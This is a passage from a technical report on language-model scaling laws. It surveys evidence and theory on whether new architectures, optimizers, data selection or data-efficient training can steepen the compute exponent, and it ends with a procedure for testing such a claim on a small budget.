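At 10^26 FLOP, however, the older rule calls for a model with about 34 trillion parameters trained on only about 480 billion tokens, and a developer would probably notice the problem before scaling that far. It is also unclear how many developers followed the rule. Still, the example shows that a mistake in scaling practice can make models across the industry improve more slowly with compute. Correcting such a mistake can help as much as a new architecture, and a smaller developer could find one without inventing anything.

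### Other architectures

Before the transformer became standard, the evidence suggested that changing the architecture could not change the exponent. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* reported in 2017 that better architectures and optimizers lowered the error curve but did not change its steepness within each domain. Its exponents relate error to the amount of training data, so they are not directly comparable with exponents for compute.

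In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained LSTMs and transformers on up to 23,000 hours of recorded speech to predict the next short stretch of sound. The compute exponent was 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer, and both curves approached the same irreducible loss. This supports the finding for text, but the transformer's exponent is only 1.18 times the LSTM's. If the curves crossed at 10^20 FLOP, a developer using a transformer could match one using an LSTM and 10^26 FLOP with about one-eighth of the compute.

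In speech, the LSTM was also better at small sizes, and Droppo and Elibol expected the transformer to overtake it as the models grew. In text, the transformer led at almost every scale anyone would test. The size at which the transformer overtakes the LSTM can therefore vary greatly with the kind of data. Droppo and Elibol describe one learning-rate schedule for both architectures, so part of the difference may come from tuning.

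No later design has clearly improved on the transformer's exponent. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, 2022) trained more than 100 models of ten designs, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The designs included modified transformers, networks that use convolutions (filters that combine neighbouring tokens) and the Performer, which replaces the transformer's attention with an approximation that takes less compute. The plain transformer had the best slope overall, although it was not always the best model at a given size.

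Several designs looked at least as good as the transformer at small sizes but fell behind at larger ones. From the "base" to the "large" size, a measure of prediction error fell by 8.4% for the plain transformer but by only 2.7% for the Performer.

These slopes are less precise than those for the LSTM and the transformer. Tay and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps rather than dividing compute optimally between model size and data, and fitted straight lines without subtracting an irreducible loss. Their results are better for ranking designs than for estimating an exponent, and the ranking favours the design developers already use.

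### Mixture-of-experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so it can have many more parameters without a matching increase in compute. Most large open models now use this design.

Its measured effect on training efficiency is modest. Based on earlier comparisons, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates a gain of at most about 2× and treats it as constant. One of those comparisons reported larger gains but did not hold compute equal.

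Tay and colleagues tested the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, at five sizes, which allows a rough check on whether its gain grows with scale. The gain here is the compute a plain transformer would need to match a Switch model, estimated by interpolating between their plain transformers, divided by the compute the Switch model used. It is about 1.2, 1.6, 1.8 and 1.9 for the four smaller sizes. For the largest it is about 0.7, meaning that the model did worse than a plain transformer with the same compute.

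A better exponent would produce a rise like the one from 1.2 to 1.9, but this rise rests on four models that span only a sevenfold range of compute. Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled the largest Switch model badly and that its result doesn't represent the design. Researchers have since found better rules for increasing the number of experts as models grow, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes that these could be scale-dependent. Whether mixture-of-experts improves the exponent is therefore still an open question, though the evidence so far supports a constant factor of about 2.

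### Optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns the errors on each batch of text into changes to the model's parameters. The simplest common one, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Adam and its variant AdamW, long the standard choice for language models, also adjust the step size for each parameter separately. Muon, a newer optimizer, adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole, and Moonshot used a version of it to train Kimi K2.

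*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that switching from SGD to AdamW barely changed the slope. Training with SGD was less stable and its curve bent slightly, so the comparison is imprecise.

*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) found a steeper slope for Muon than for SGD in a language model with about 100 million parameters. But the model size stayed fixed and only the data increased, so the result concerns the data exponent, not the compute exponent. It is also of limited use to a developer today, because rivals use AdamW or Muon rather than SGD.

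The more relevant comparison, between Muon and AdamW, shows lower loss at the same compute but no clear change in the exponent. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) fitted exponents of about 0.05 for AdamW, Muon and a new variant called MuonMD. The exponents are this low because they describe total loss. To reach a loss of 2.635, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as MuonMD.

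Other studies disagree about whether Muon's gain persists as models grow. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned AdamW and ten alternatives and compared them on models from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. In one widely used recipe, adjusting only AdamW's learning rate made training twice as fast. They concluded that many published claims of a twofold gain reflected a weak baseline. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the speedup from Muon and similar optimizers fell from 1.4 times for the smallest models to 1.1 times for the largest.

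*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such declines come from choosing the wrong settings for large models, which take too much compute to tune directly. When the learning rate and other settings were scaled by rules derived from theory, the gain stayed near 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong scaling, it quickly disappeared. Wen and colleagues extrapolated the settings for their largest model from smaller ones, so this explanation is plausible, though unproven.

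In both studies, the new optimizer's curve is at best parallel to AdamW's. One recent optimizer, ADANA, may do better. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* introduces ADANA, which averages its updates over an increasingly long stretch of past training as the run goes on. The paper argues that useful information in language is spread over long stretches of text, so averaging over a fixed stretch of training suits short runs better than long ones. Between 45 million and 2.6 billion parameters, ADANA's advantage over AdamW grew with scale to a factor of about 1.4, while Muon's advantage shrank.

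A growing advantage is the sign of a better exponent, but ADANA's improvement in the exponent would be small. The models from 186 million to 2.6 billion parameters span a 250-fold range of compute. Even if ADANA had started level with AdamW at the bottom of that range and gained the whole factor of 1.4 within it, its exponent would be only about 6% larger. Among the real training runs compared earlier, the smallest increase required was 22%, for the gap between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5.

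ADANA's result may also depend on batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. The ADANA team used batches of about 65,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Wen and colleagues argue that small batches favour optimizers that average over many updates, because each update is noisier. In the ADANA team's early tests, the gain seemed to persist with larger batches, but they did not run a full study.

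*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) shows how easily a fit can suggest a change of exponent that isn't there. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with five optimizers, in more than 250 runs. Fitting a separate Chinchilla formula to each optimizer's results implied a compute exponent of about 0.21 for AdamW and 0.16 for Muon. Muon was the better optimizer, but its exponent appeared much worse because the fit offset it with a lower irreducible loss.

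They then gave all the optimizers the same exponents and irreducible loss and let only the efficiency factors vary. This predicted the losses of the 1.5-billion-parameter models with less than half the error. Muon behaved as if it had 2.08 times as much data as AdamW on one family of models and 1.41 times as much on another. Over this range, any difference between the true exponents is too small to be useful for forecasting, though the better predictions don't prove that the exponents are equal.

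Results from a simplified mathematical model are more optimistic. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) simulates a regression problem in which some patterns in the data are much stronger than others. Ordinary gradient descent learns the strong patterns quickly and the weak ones very slowly. An optimizer that evens out these speeds also learns the weak patterns, so a larger model makes better use of its extra capacity.

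On data meant to resemble language, the toy model's exponent for model size was 0.12 with gradient descent, 0.16 with a stand-in for AdamW and 0.31 with a stand-in for Muon. If real language models behaved this way, switching from AdamW to Muon would nearly double that exponent, and the increase would have shown up in the studies above. The toy model leaves out most of what makes a language model work, including its ability to learn new internal features. Ramani and Jain acknowledge this and propose a test on real models, which they did not have the budget to run.

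### Over-training

Developers often train a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. This practice, called over-training, could in principle change the exponent, which would make the matching condition misleading for commercial models.

Over-training, which means using more training tokens per parameter than is optimal, appears not to change the exponent. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) trained models on three datasets, using from 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly optimal, to 640. The reducible losses formed parallel lines on logarithmic axes, meaning that the exponent stayed about the same and only the coefficient changed. A formula fitted to small runs also predicted the loss of a heavily over-trained model with 1.4 billion parameters, which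 took 300 times as much compute as those runs.

Gadre and colleagues' formula gives how much extra compute over-training requires. With an exponent of 0.155, a run that uses 32 times the optimal number of tokens per parameter reaches the same loss as a compute-optimal run with about 2.4 times less compute. If both developers over-train to the same degree, this factor cancels and the required ratio of exponents stays the same. If only the larger one does, the compute gap that the smaller developer has to close shrinks by a factor of about 2.4, but the smaller developer gives up the savings in running costs that over-training brings.

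### Better data and better model recipes

An experiment published in September 2026 directly compared the contributions of data and model design. The researchers combined seven model recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, with seven public collections of training text from the same years. They trained the combinations with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 from six years of better model recipes.

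All the recipes were transformers, so their small gain fits the component tests, which also found little improvement within transformers at small scale. The larger gain from data suggests that some of what people call algorithmic progress came from choosing better text.

The product of the two gains is about 44, but when the researchers measured both changes together, they found an improvement of only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The benchmarks were noisy, the tuning focused on the learning rate, and choosing a different recipe or text for a given year could have changed the result noticeably.

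The experiment measured the gains of 12.0 and 3.7 only at 10^19 FLOP, a small scale, so it also doesn't show whether either gain grows with scale or affects the exponent. The researchers think careful filtering may matter less for larger models, which have room to learn from poorer text as well. They also think some model improvements matter mainly because they keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that a test at this scale would miss.

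The table brings these results together. A gain is the factor by which the older method needs more compute.

| Change | Effect on the exponent | Effect on the coefficient, or gain | Scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to 2017-style transformer, text | 0.067 to 0.089 | Coefficient rises from 39.7 to 74.9 because the line is steeper | 1.6M–29M parameters |
| Transformer components after 2017 | 0.089 to 0.093 | Gain of about 1.3 | 1.6M–29M parameters |
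| LSTM to transformer, speech | 0.167 to 0.197 | LSTM better at small sizes | About two orders of magnitude in model size |
| Kaplan's to Hoffmann's division of compute | About 0.076 to 0.154 at very large scale | Gain of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Calculated from a fitted formula |
| Plain transformer to other designs of 2022 or earlier | None better, several worse | Some better at small sizes | 15M–40B parameters |
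| Ordinary model to mixture-of-experts | No clear change | Gain of up to about 2 | 174M–30B parameters for the Switch Transformer |
| SGD to AdamW | Almost none | Gain of about 1.7 | Millions of parameters |
| AdamW to Muon | No consistent change | Gain of 1.1 to 2 | 50M–1.5B parameters |
| AdamW to ADANA | Perhaps up to 6% larger | Gain of up to 1.4 | 45M–2.6B parameters |
| Over-training | Almost none | Coefficient rises; costs a factor of about 2.4 at 32 times the optimal ratio | 11M–1.4B parameters |
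| Model recipes, 2019 to 2025 | Not measured | Gain of 3.7 | 10^17–10^19 FLOP |
| Training data, 2019 to 2025 | Not measured | Gain of 12.0 | 10^17–10^19 FLOP |

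## What could make the curve steeper: theory, data selection and learning from less data

In most theories of scaling, the exponent depends mainly on the data and only secondarily on the model. If these theories are right, they help explain why so few new architectures and optimizers have changed it. A larger change could then come from, for example, selecting training text better or learning more from each piece of it.

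Many of these ideas would improve only one part of the curve. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, α combines p, the exponent for model size, with q, the exponent for data:

1/α = 1/p + 1/q

For Chinchilla, p is 0.34 and the data exponent q is 0.28, which gives an α of 0.154. Doubling only q would raise α by 38%. The worked example, with a hundredfold compute gap and a crossing point at 10^20 FLOP, requires an α 1.5 times as large. To reach that by improving only the data exponent, a developer would need a q of about 0.71, two and a half times its current value.

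### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derive the exponent for model size from geometry. Suppose a model has to approximate a smooth function of d variables. It divides the space of inputs into small cubes and fits a straight-line approximation in each. With N parameters it can afford roughly N cubes, so each cube has a side proportional to N^(−1/d). The error inside a cube grows with the square of its side, and the loss grows with the square of the error. The reducible loss is therefore proportional to

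N^(−4/d)

Progress is slow when d is large, because halving the side of every cube takes 2^d times as many parameters. Raw text has very many dimensions, but a trained network compresses it into the features that help predict the next token. Sharma and Kaplan take d to be the number of dimensions that remain, which they call the intrinsic dimension.

The formula held closely in experiments where one small network learned to imitate another with a known number of inputs. It is much less precise for language. Strictly, the theory predicts only that the exponent should be at least about 4/d. The size exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured would correspond to 53 dimensions, and Hoffmann and colleagues' later exponent of 0.34, which describes only the reducible loss, would correspond to about 12. Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 dimensions in a GPT-type model, so both exponents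 are above the minimum, but the minimum is too low to predict the exponent for language.

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended the argument to the amount of data and tested it by altering the data. Grouping 100 classes of images into broader categories left the data exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it markedly. The exponent also rose with the network's width, up to a point. On standard image collections, the relation between exponent and dimension was "less clear" than in the artificial experiments.

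Under this theory, a new architecture can make the curve steeper only by representing the same text in fewer dimensions. An exponent 1.5 times as large would require a third fewer dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan expected architectures to differ little, partly because LSTMs and transformers had shown similar exponents in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. The later comparison found a 39% difference between the two exponents. This is consistent with the theory if transformers represent text in fewer dimensions than LSTMs do, but Sharma and Kaplan left that measurement to future work.

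They also describe how a network could get a better exponent on a high-dimensional problem. If the problem splits into independent parts, the network can learn each part separately, and only the part with the most dimensions limits the exponent. An architecture that found such a split in language would have a steeper curve.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) assume that predicting text takes many separate skills, such as recalling a fact or adding two numbers, and that models learn the most frequently useful skills first. If the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(a+1)), then all the skills after the first n have a combined frequency proportional to n^(−a). A model that has learned only the first n skills fails when it needs one of the others, so its reducible loss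 falls as n^(−a).

If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the size exponent is a. If every skill must appear in the training data a fixed number of times to be learned, n grows only as D^(1/(a+1)), because rarer skills need more data to appear that often. The data exponent is then a/(a+1).

With a size exponent of 0.34, this predicts a data exponent of 0.25. Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.28, and a later refit of their data gave 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the theory predicts the size exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

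Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks. The network learned each subtask suddenly, but the average loss fell along a smooth power law. In real language models, by contrast, predictions for most tokens improved at several different scales, so a typical prediction probably depends on several skills.

An architecture that needs half as many parameters or examples for every skill would lower the coefficient but not change the exponent. An architecture would change the exponent only if the reduction were larger for rarer skills. A developer could also choose training text in which rare skills appear more often.

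### How much the text determines

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponent from two measurements of the text, with no free parameters. The first, γ, describes how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the preceding text gets longer. The second, β, describes how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them.

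With P tokens of training data, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2), and a model can't detect correlations weaker than that. The context length it can use therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)), and its reducible loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)). The prediction matched the results of small transformers of two designs, trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles.

Architecture matters because a model can reach the exponent that the text allows only if it quickly learns whatever lies within its usable context. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and older statistical methods to fail at this. Even a good architecture presumably can't exceed that exponent, unless it detects distant dependencies by some means other than correlations between pairs of tokens. The LSTM's lower exponent would be consistent with an architecture falling short, although the experiments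 covered only transformers.

The power law in scaling may not come from power laws in the text. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found similar scaling when they trained models on random walks on graphs, even though this data has no power-law correlations. The data exponent still depended on the data, falling steadily as they moved from simple word-pair statistics to natural language.

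Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that today's language models all share the same exponents. One reason is the softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. To approach a confident prediction, the outputs must keep growing, but the training signal that makes them grow fades as the prediction improves. Loss therefore falls as a power law in training time, and so roughly in data, with an exponent of 1/3. They also derive an exponent of 1/3 for model size, from how models pack features into their width and average out errors across their layers. Together these give a compute exponent of 1/6, or about 0.167, close to Chinchilla's 0.154.

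Formulas with these fixed exponents fit three families of models well, but other formulas can fit the same losses, so the good fits are limited support for the exponents. The mechanisms for width and depth also have less evidence than the one for training time. If Liu and Gore are right, changes to data or architecture usually affect only the coefficients, and a steeper curve requires breaking one of the mechanisms.

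Their analysis includes one possible way to make the curve steeper. If a model's layers acted as successive steps of a single smooth process, the part of the loss due to limited depth would fall in inverse proportion to the cube of the depth, rather than to the depth itself as it does today. In their formula, this raises the size exponent from 0.33 to 0.43 but α only from 0.167 to 0.188, a 12.5% increase. Closing even the gap between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 would require a 22% increase.

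Liu and Gore suggest that the rival theories may describe different stages of training. Early on, the data exponent would depend on the text and lie between 0.14 and 0.19, as predicted from language statistics, and later it would approach 1/3. If so, a better exponent measured in small, early runs might disappear in large ones.

None of these theories is settled. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, notes that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on architectural details, and that theory only partly explains why. The rigorous results it surveys do not cover transformers.

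### Choosing the training data

When a developer picks training examples at random, each new one tends to be less useful than the last, because the model can already handle more of them. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher and colleagues (2022) studied whether careful selection could avoid this. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), they calculated the error of a perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks, trained on a selected subset of a larger dataset. With a good enough measure of which examples to keep, the error fell faster than a power law and could approach an exponential decline. They also got error to fall faster than a power law with image-recognition networks on real datasets, including ImageNet.

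An exponential decline in error would be a much bigger change than a better exponent, because each halving of the error would require adding a fixed amount of data instead of multiplying the data by a fixed factor.

The gain depends on ranking examples well while keeping only a small part of the pool, and later work found this hard to do. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) examined methods that score each example and keep the highest-scoring ones. When they kept 30% of the data or less, the selected data no longer resembled the original distribution, and most of the methods did worse than random selection. The paper concludes that such methods can't beat the power law in this range, which is where the largest gains should be.

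Selection also takes compute. Scoring a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter of the scoring model, while training on it takes 6 per parameter of the trained model. Suppose a developer keeps one token in ten and uses a scoring model a tenth the size of the model it trains. Scoring then takes about a third as much compute as training. If the developer keeps one token in a hundred, scoring takes more than three times as much compute as training, though the developer can reuse the scores for later models.

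The best evidence for language models comes from *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained more than 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, on 23 versions of a web-text collection. Some versions left out low-quality or duplicate pages, and others contained text rewritten by a language model. These treatments changed the exponents as well as the coefficients, but did not consistently improve them. One exponent rose when the researchers removed offensive content and fell when they then removed garbled text. Neither the dimension theory nor the frequency theory reliably predicted such changes.

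The fitted exponents are also uncertain. Across the datasets, a higher exponent usually came with a higher coefficient, as happens when raising both together fits the data about equally well. Some of the fits also appear to put the irreducible loss at effectively zero. The ranking of datasets changed with scale, so a filter that looked best in small runs could be a poor choice for large ones.

Data selection can therefore change the exponent, but no published recipe reliably raises it for language.

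### Better features and better optimizers

Theorists describe two ways a neural network can learn. In the lazy regime, its internal features hardly change from their random starting values, and training adjusts only how the network combines them. In the feature-learning regime, the features also adapt to the task.

In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) solved a simplified model that covers both the lazy regime and feature learning. They measure a task's difficulty by a number, here called b, which is below 1 for hard tasks that the starting features represent poorly. For these tasks, the loss falls with training time t as t^(−b) in the lazy regime and as t^(−2b/(1+b)) with feature learning. Feature learning therefore nearly doubles the exponent when b is close to 0 and raises it by a third when b is 0.5, but it doesn't change the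 exponent once b reaches 1.

Tests with small networks and image classifiers supported the division, and real datasets seem to be on the hard side of it. But the exponent for model size stays the same, so the compute exponent improves less than the training-time exponent.

Language models already learn features, so they presumably benefit from this gain already. The result still matters because it shows that changing how a model learns can raise the exponent on the same data. In experiments by Bahri and colleagues, trained features also scaled noticeably better than random ones.

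Theories of optimizers use similar simplified models. In *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024) worked out the compute exponent for SGD. This exponent depends on the complexity of the data and of the function the model has to learn, and different combinations produce four main regimes. Model size limits progress in some regimes, and noise from the optimizer limits it in others.

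*Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (Ferbach, Everett and colleagues, 2025) showed that a different optimizer can improve these exponents. Momentum, a common addition to SGD, averages each update with earlier ones. Momentum with a fixed averaging period left the exponents unchanged, but a method called DANA improved them by lengthening the period during training and varying the strength of the momentum on a suitable schedule. ADANA, whose advantage over AdamW grew slightly with scale, uses a similar lengthening average.

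In this model, the data vary more in some directions than in others, and the scale of variation in the j-th direction falls as j^(−s). DANA improves the exponent only when s is above 1/2, so that the strongest directions account for most of the variation. Below 1/2 it does no worse than SGD, and Ferbach and colleagues leave open whether any optimizer could do better there. DANA also had a better exponent than SGD when they trained LSTMs on text, though again, a developer's rivals don't use SGD.

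Another simplified model leads to the opposite conclusion. Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, studied only a language model's softmax output layer and compared seven optimizers. They split the loss into a part due to predictions that are not yet confident enough and a part due to predictions that favour the wrong answer. SGD reduces both parts with exponents near 1/3. Adam reduces the first part faster, with an exponent of 0.48, but the second much more slowly, at 0.08.

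But after the researchers tuned the learning rate for each amount of data, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.341 under both SGD and Adam, and the other optimizers gave similar results. In their analysis, twice the first exponent plus the second is always about 1. An optimizer can therefore speed up one part only by slowing the other, and the best achievable loss keeps the same exponent.

Adam's best learning rate fell by a factor of about 1.8 for every tenfold increase in data, while SGD's hardly changed. A developer that kept Adam's learning rate fixed as data grew would therefore get a flatter curve than one that retuned it.

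The optimizer does change the exponent in Ramani and Jain's toy model, but that model has no softmax. Measurements of Muon and AdamW on real language models fit the results of Lee and colleagues better.

### When text is scarce

The compute exponent applies only while a developer can find more text. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 1.8 trillion tokens, and one of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, needs about 41 trillion. Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, cite estimates that each year web text grows by about 3% while training compute grows fourfold. Once a developer has used all the suitable text, the relevant curve is loss against data, and extra compute helps only if it can substitute for extra text.

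The obvious way to use extra compute is to train a larger model or make several passes, called epochs, through the same text. The first few repetitions work almost as well as new text, but eventually the model overfits, meaning it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. The Chinchilla formula does not account for this because it treats every token as new. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate penalty for overfitting.

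Kim and colleagues looked for training methods that keep improving when the text is fixed and compute is unlimited. With 200 million tokens of web text, the standard approach reached a loss of 3.75 at best, even after they tuned the model size and number of epochs. They then raised weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters during training and so discourages memorisation, to about 30 times its usual value. With this change, larger models kept getting better, and the fitted curve levelled off at a loss of 3.43.

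Ensembles, which average the predictions of several models trained separately from different random starting points, did better still. With strong weight decay, the estimated limit as the models grow in both number and size was 3.17. The standard approach would need 5.17 times as much text to reach it. That figure is an extrapolation, but an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models that was actually trained did as well as the standard approach would with 3.75 times as much text.

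This was a constant-factor gain. The new methods lowered the coefficient for data but did not change the exponent, which was 0.23 or 0.24 for all the methods between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens.

They also took far more compute. Training the five models for eight epochs each, the number that suited a single model of that size, takes about 7 × 10^19 FLOP, more than 20 times as much as the best standard run on the same text. An ensemble also takes more compute to run, but a developer can train one smaller model to imitate it. A single 300-million-parameter model trained this way kept 83% of the improvement from an ensemble of eight.

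Q Labs, a research company, has turned this approach into a scaling law. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) adds an overfitting penalty and a term for ensembling to the Chinchilla formula, so that it predicts loss from the amount of unique text, the model size, the number of epochs and the number of models in the ensemble. Earlier laws for fixed datasets predicted that loss would eventually rise with compute, but under this one it keeps falling, provided that weight decay increases steeply with model size and epochs. The rules for these settings remained close to optimal at 16 times the compute used to fit them.

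Some of the ensembling requires no extra training. Vegesna and colleagues repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate during the second half of a run, save a copy of the model at each low point and average the copies' predictions. Adding independently trained models improves the result further, but each one takes another full run.

Extrapolated to 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 FLOP, the law gives an optimum of about 7,000 times as many total parameters across the ensemble as Chinchilla's rule gives. That compute budget is 200 times the estimate for training Grok 4. The extrapolation is also very long, since the examples shown for the weight-decay rule used only 50 million tokens.

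A smaller developer would benefit greatly from such methods if it alone had them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a rival using the standard approach could not get the loss below 3.75 on the same text with any amount of compute. The methods therefore have the same effect as lowering the irreducible loss. Extra compute also helps little once a model is near the limit for its text. On the curve fitted in the experiment, going from 1.4 billion to 14 billion parameters lowers the loss by only 0.03 nats.

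But the methods are public, and they use extra compute to lower loss, so they favour the developer with the most compute to spare. The larger developer also runs short of text first. A smaller one training with 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP needs only about 2 to 6 trillion tokens, and if it can get them, training on new text works better than using many times the compute on text it already has. The main exception is a specialised field or a language with little written material, where text is scarce for everyone and a small developer may own the best collection.

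### What the comparison with people shows

People learn language from far less text than models do. Vegesna and colleagues put the difference at a factor of a million, but their own figures give a ratio of 150,000. They estimate that a person learns from about 200 million tokens, compared with 30 trillion for a large training run.

The gap is good evidence that a learner can become fluent without reading trillions of words, so fluency probably doesn't inherently require as much text as today's models use. But a count of tokens leaves out much of what a person learns from, including years of seeing and acting in the world and whatever evolution built into the brain. Models also learn a wider range of languages and subjects than any person does.

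Comparing a person with a language model does not show that a better exponent exists, because a person gives us only one point on a curve. Suppose a person with 200 million tokens predicts text as well as a model with 30 trillion. The difference would be explained by a coefficient 28 times lower with the same data exponent of 0.28, or by an exponent about three times as large if the two curves crossed at a million tokens.

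Learning from less data also doesn't necessarily take less compute, as the ensembles show. But by the usual formula, training a 100-trillion-parameter model once on 200 million tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than Chinchilla took. No current method comes close to learning as much from such a run as a person does, but if someone found one that did, a small developer would have enough compute to use it.

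The relation between the exponents also limits how much such a method could steepen the curve. If loss fell so fast with data that text was no longer a constraint, the compute exponent would rise to the size exponent of 0.34, about 2.2 times its present value. In the worked example, that would cover a compute gap of about 2,000-fold. Covering a larger gap would require a higher size exponent or a lower coefficient.

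Sutskever's complaint that models generalise much worse than people is about the same gap. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI systems doing AI research could eventually find a learning algorithm as data-efficient as a person. Its main reason is that learning algorithms carry over well from one domain to another. The same algorithm mastered both chess and Go, and the transformer, designed for text, also works for sound and images. An algorithm developed on tasks inside a data centre would therefore probably work on tasks outside it. But if AI systems do find such an algorithm, the developers with the most compute to run those systems have the best chance of getting it first.

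## Testing a claimed exponent on a small budget

No published method reliably raises the exponent for language, so a developer that thinks it has found one must test the claim with much less compute than its main training run. A good test uses roughly 4% of a 10^24 FLOP budget. A careless test of two identical methods can show an improvement nearly as large as the transformer's over the LSTM.

### The procedure

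Researchers estimate a scaling law from a ladder, a series of models of increasing size. The models usually share an architecture and a training distribution, as *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* notes, and differ only in size and amount of data. Comparing two methods takes two ladders:

1. Train one ladder with the old method and one with the new, on the same text, with the same tokenizer and the same way of counting compute.
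2. Tune each method separately at several sizes, because the best learning rate and batch size differ between methods and change as models grow.
3. Find the compute-optimal frontier. This means training several model sizes at each compute budget and taking the lowest loss. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used seven sizes per budget in one of their experiments.
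4. Fit E, A and α to each frontier, once with the same E for both methods and once with separate values.
5. Report the whole range of curves that fit about equally well, along with the fitting method. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, point out that studies differ in the equation they fit, the training setup and the optimization method, and that each choice can change the conclusion.
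6. Write down the loss that each fit predicts for a larger run, and only then train that run.

The last step matters because a developer that has already seen the large run can usually find a curve that passes through it. The open-model project Marin took this step with its Delphi models. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a forecast registered in advance predicted the loss of a 10^23 FLOP run to within 0.2%, using 1/300 of the run's compute. On Gundlach and colleagues' curve, a 0.2% error at that scale is about 0.004 nats, the same as misjudging the compute by 9%.

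In the worked example, the exponents are 0.155 and 0.233, and the curves cross at 10^20 FLOP. At 10^22 FLOP, they predict a loss of 2.12 nats for the old method and 1.99 for the new one. If the new method's curve flattened to the old slope above 10^21 FLOP, its loss would be 2.05, and the prediction would be too low by 0.06 nats, many times the error in Marin's forecast.

Suppose each ladder runs from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP, with two budgets per order of magnitude and seven model sizes at each budget. Training each ladder takes about 10^22 FLOP. Adding a larger run of 10^22 FLOP with each method brings the total for both methods to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. Tuning adds little if most of it happens on small models. For example, trying 256 combinations of settings at both 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

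### How long the ladder should be

A ladder of training runs should span about four orders of magnitude of compute, because over a short range a small error in a measured loss causes a large error in the exponent.

A simple calculation shows how large. Take three compute budgets, each s times the one before, with losses L₁, L₂ and L₃. Subtracting neighbouring losses removes E, which leaves

(L₁ − L₂)/(L₂ − L₃) = s^α

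In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, Zhao and Ren (2026) use differences of this kind to get a first estimate of the exponent without knowing E. On Gundlach and colleagues' curve, the loss falls by 0.521 nats from 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP and by 0.365 from 10^19 to 10^20. The ratio of the two drops is 1.43, or 10^0.155, and 0.155 is the curve's exponent.

The table gives the exponents that result if the middle loss is wrong by 0.01 nats in either direction. The last column shows how much better one of two identical methods could appear if their errors had opposite signs.

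| Ladder (FLOP) | Span in orders of magnitude | Estimated exponent (true value 0.155) | Largest false ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 to 10^20 | 2 | 0.135 to 0.175 | 1.30 |
| 10^17.5 to 10^20.5 | 3 | 0.146 to 0.164 | 1.13 |
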